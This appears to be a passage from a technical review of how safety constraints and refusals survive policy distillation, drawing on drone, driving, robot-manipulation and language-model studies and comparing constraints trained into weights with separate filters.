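The researchers then trained students to fly a simulated 27-gram quadcopter to a target within two seconds. One teacher did not account for safety, a second avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and a third had trained against an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. Each student learned off-policy from 3,000 recorded commands covering 30 targets and was then tested on 10 new targets. The table shows the typical error relative to the size of the teacher's command, calculated from the published squared errors.

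| Teacher | Familiar targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.6% | 5% |
| Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.8% | 12% |
| Withstands pushes | 0.8% | 14% |

All the students copied their teachers almost perfectly on familiar targets. On new targets, the safe teachers' students made errors more than twice as large as those of the unsafe teacher's student. Slutzky and colleagues report only how far the students' commands differed from their teachers', not how often the drone entered a forbidden cube. An error of 12% could be harmless or disastrous depending on where it occurs, as the bend shows.

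They found the same pattern in a language model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama learned to enter customer records through a web browser by imitating GPT-5.2, which was run either with or without safety rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data. The student's imitation error rose from 16.5 on familiar tasks to 25.9 on new ones when GPT-5.2 had the rules, but only from 15.8 to 16.9 when it didn't.

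An MOPD student's coding skill could therefore generalise to new kinds of request more reliably than its refusals do. On-policy training alone wouldn't solve this, because the student would still train only on the tasks in the training set.

### Driving with explicit constraints

Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, distilled driving policies into students with and without explicit constraints. They trained a small and a large teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator where the policy drives many cars at once. Each student kept most of its teacher's network and replaced the final part, which chooses the controls.

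The plain student outputs steering and acceleration directly. The planner student instead outputs targets, such as a speed and a heading, and weights for how closely to follow each. A planner then calculates the best controls for the next second, applies only the first of them, and repeats the calculation a tenth of a second later. The constrained student uses the same planner but requires it to keep the car's body at least 20 centimetres inside the road edges and outside an ellipse around each of the four nearest cars.

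Hartmann and Naghizadeh used DAgger, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher drives at first and the student gradually takes over. The table gives failure rates in percent, combining collisions and departures from the road. The students' figures are averages over nine training runs.

| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 24.5 | 18.1 | 29.8 |
| Plain student | 22.6 | 20.5 | 29.9 |
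| Planner student | 22.4 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| Constrained student | 18.0 | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Large teacher | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Plain student | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Planner student | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Constrained student | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Distillation alone made the small policy somewhat less safe on nuPlan, where the plain student failed 20.5% of the time and its teacher 18.1%. The teacher had trained on both CARLA and nuPlan maps, but the distillation used only CARLA maps. The student may therefore have lost some of its teacher's safe behaviour on maps that weren't used in distillation, much as a language model might lose refusals in a format missing from its safety prompts. The large policy lost almost no safety, so this kind of loss isn't inevitable.

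With constraints, the small student's failure rate on CARLA was 18.0%, compared with the teacher's 24.5%. On nuPlan, the constraints offset the loss from distillation, so the student matched its teacher. They added little to the large policy on CARLA and nuPlan, probably because that teacher seldom came near the limits. They helped it more on Waymo, whose scenes neither the teachers nor the students had trained on, mostly by keeping cars on the road. A program can calculate the distance to the road edge as easily on a new map as on an old one, but in these tests it had exact map data, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

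The small constrained student still failed in nearly a fifth of cases. The planner's limits are soft, so it can exceed them for a penalty, because sometimes no safe action exists. It also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction, and its ellipses only roughly cover a car that is crossing the road.

#### Constraints added after training

The constraints made driving worse when the researchers switched them on only after distillation. On a set of CARLA scenes, the large planner student failed 4.5% of the time without constraints. Adding limits at the road edges raised the failure rate to 13.5%, and adding the ellipses as well raised it to 30.7%. The network had learned to set targets for a planner without limits, and those targets no longer produced sensible driving once the limits were on.

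Training with the constraints from the start did not solve the problem at first. An early version had a penalty of 100 per unit for exceeding a limit, but no restriction on the weights the network gave its targets. During distillation those weights grew to a total of about 825 at each planned step, so breaking a limit was penalized less than missing a target. The student failed 11.0% of the time. Hartmann and Naghizadeh then fixed the total of the weights, which kept the penalty for breaking a limit comparatively high, and let the network vary the importance of each moment in the plan. This version failed 5.0% of the time, close to the student without constraints. These are single runs, but they show that distillation can weaken even an explicit constraint if the network controls the weight of competing goals.

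### Distilling the cost into the weights

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, put physical limits into the weights instead, so that a robot needs no separate safety component when it runs. They start from a trained diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. They don't train a safety teacher. They define one by reweighting the original policy $\mu$ according to the cost of each action:

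$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \mu(a\mid s)\,e^{-\lambda c(s,a)}$$

If the original policy pokes an egg in 60% of attempts, and each poke counts as one violation, then a multiplier of $\lambda=2$ reduces pokes to 17% and $\lambda=4$ reduces them to 2.7%. Meeting a 5% limit would require $\lambda\approx3.35$. Wu and colleagues choose the multipliers before training rather than adjusting them until the policy meets a limit, so the method does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

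Sampling from this teacher takes a lot of computation, but the student can learn from the teacher's noise-removal steps, which are the original policy's steps plus an adjustment towards lower cost. Training is on-policy, and only during training does the method need the positions of objects, which it uses to calculate the costs. A simulator supplies these positions, and for real robots Wu and colleagues estimated them with existing 3D perception software. The method still worked well when they added errors of about 2 centimetres to the positions.

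If the constraint is too strong at the start, the policy collapses. The robot moves in ways the original policy never did, reaches unfamiliar situations, and acts worse there. It can't recover because training doesn't reward it for completing the task. Wu and colleagues therefore increase the strength gradually and use the latest student as the base for the next teacher. When they applied the full constraint at once, the success rate fell to nearly zero on both tasks in that comparison, and a multiplier that was too large caused the same failure. A robot that hardly acts may break few rules, but it is useless, as is a language model that refuses every request.

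The table shows results for four policies in simulation, averaged over seven two-armed tasks such as pouring water and stacking blocks. A run counts as safe only if it meets all the safety requirements. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45 | 73 | 41 | 65 |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
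| RDT-1B | 56 | 79 | 36 | 62 |
| π0.5 | 56 | 81 | 37 | 62 |

Safety and success rose together, which is less surprising here than it would be for refusals. A gripper that pokes a bottle tends to knock it over, so avoiding the unsafe act also helps with the task. Even after training, though, RDT-1B often violated the constraint. It stacked the blocks in 89% of runs but did so safely in at most 24% of all runs.

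On-policy training again did better than off-policy training. On four of the tasks, it raised Diffusion Policy's average safe rate from 36% to 71%, while the best of three off-policy versions reached 46%. A separate component that corrected the original policy's actions at run time reached 50%, so training the constraint into the weights on-policy worked better than that guardrail. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the constraint lasts when the robots are later trained on new tasks.

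### A guide for an unsafe student

Yang and colleagues combined a learned constraint with intervention by a second policy, the guide. They first trained the guide to explore while keeping its safety cost low, without any information about the later task. A student then learned the task by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for actions the guide was likely to take. The weight of that bonus rose when the student's cost was over the limit and fell when the student was safe. During training, the guide also took control for the rest of a run as soon as the student incurred any cost.

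In three simulated navigation tasks, using a safe guide policy to help train a student kept average safety costs within the limit throughout training, and the student could then act safely alone. When the student instead started as a copy of a safely pre-trained policy, training on the new reward led to violations. When the guide generated all the training data, the data were safe but the student failed to learn a good, safe policy. The method assumes that the same actions are dangerous in the guide's training and in the later task.

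An MOPD developer could adapt the variable weight by regularly measuring the refusal rate during distillation and increasing the weight of the safety loss whenever the rate fell below a target. The safety teacher's signal already grows when refusals weaken, but in the earlier example with a constant opposing push, the student still settled at a lower refusal rate than its teacher. A rising weight would keep adding pressure until the student reached the target, though the developer would also need to watch for over-refusal.

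### In the weights or in a separate component

A constraint in the weights needs no extra sensors or calculation at run time, and it can shape a whole action instead of interrupting it at the last moment. But later training can erode it, and a developer can detect this only by testing. A separate component isn't part of the distilled policy, so its rules stay the same when the developer retrains the policy, and an engineer can read them. However, it depends on correct measurements, and as the driving experiments show, the policy may perform badly unless it trains with the component in place.

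Such a component is fairly easy to write for a distance or a speed. The quantity has a unit, sensors can measure it, and engineers can use physics to predict how each action will change it. If they know that a sensor can be wrong by two centimetres, they can add a margin of that size.

Refusal has no such quantity to measure. An app that secretly forwards someone's messages might need much the same code as a harmless backup app. The difference is whether the phone's owner has agreed, which a rule about the words or the code can't measure. A harmful answer can also consist of sentences that are each harmless, so checking every token, as the planner checks every step, could miss it.

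The usual substitute is a classifier that checks the request or the answer and blocks it if it seems harmful. Such a filter can compensate for refusals lost in distillation. In the earlier worked example, the multi-task student failed to refuse 16% of harmful prompts and its safety teacher 4%. A filter that caught 90% of the student's harmful answers would reduce the student's rate to 1.6%, below the unfiltered teacher's 4%. But the student probably complies most often when a harmful request looks harmless, and the filter may miss the same cases. If it caught only half of the harmful answers, 8% of harmful prompts would still get one. The filter is also a learned model, so its developer has to measure its attack success rate and over-refusal too.

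Explicit rules are more practical for some actions that a language model takes through software. A program can limit how much money an agent spends or which files it deletes. In Slutzky and colleagues' customer-record tasks, a few lines of code could disable the save button until the agent had sent the user a message. The program would still have to recognise which records contain personal data, but fields such as email addresses and phone numbers are easier to recognise than the intentions behind a request.
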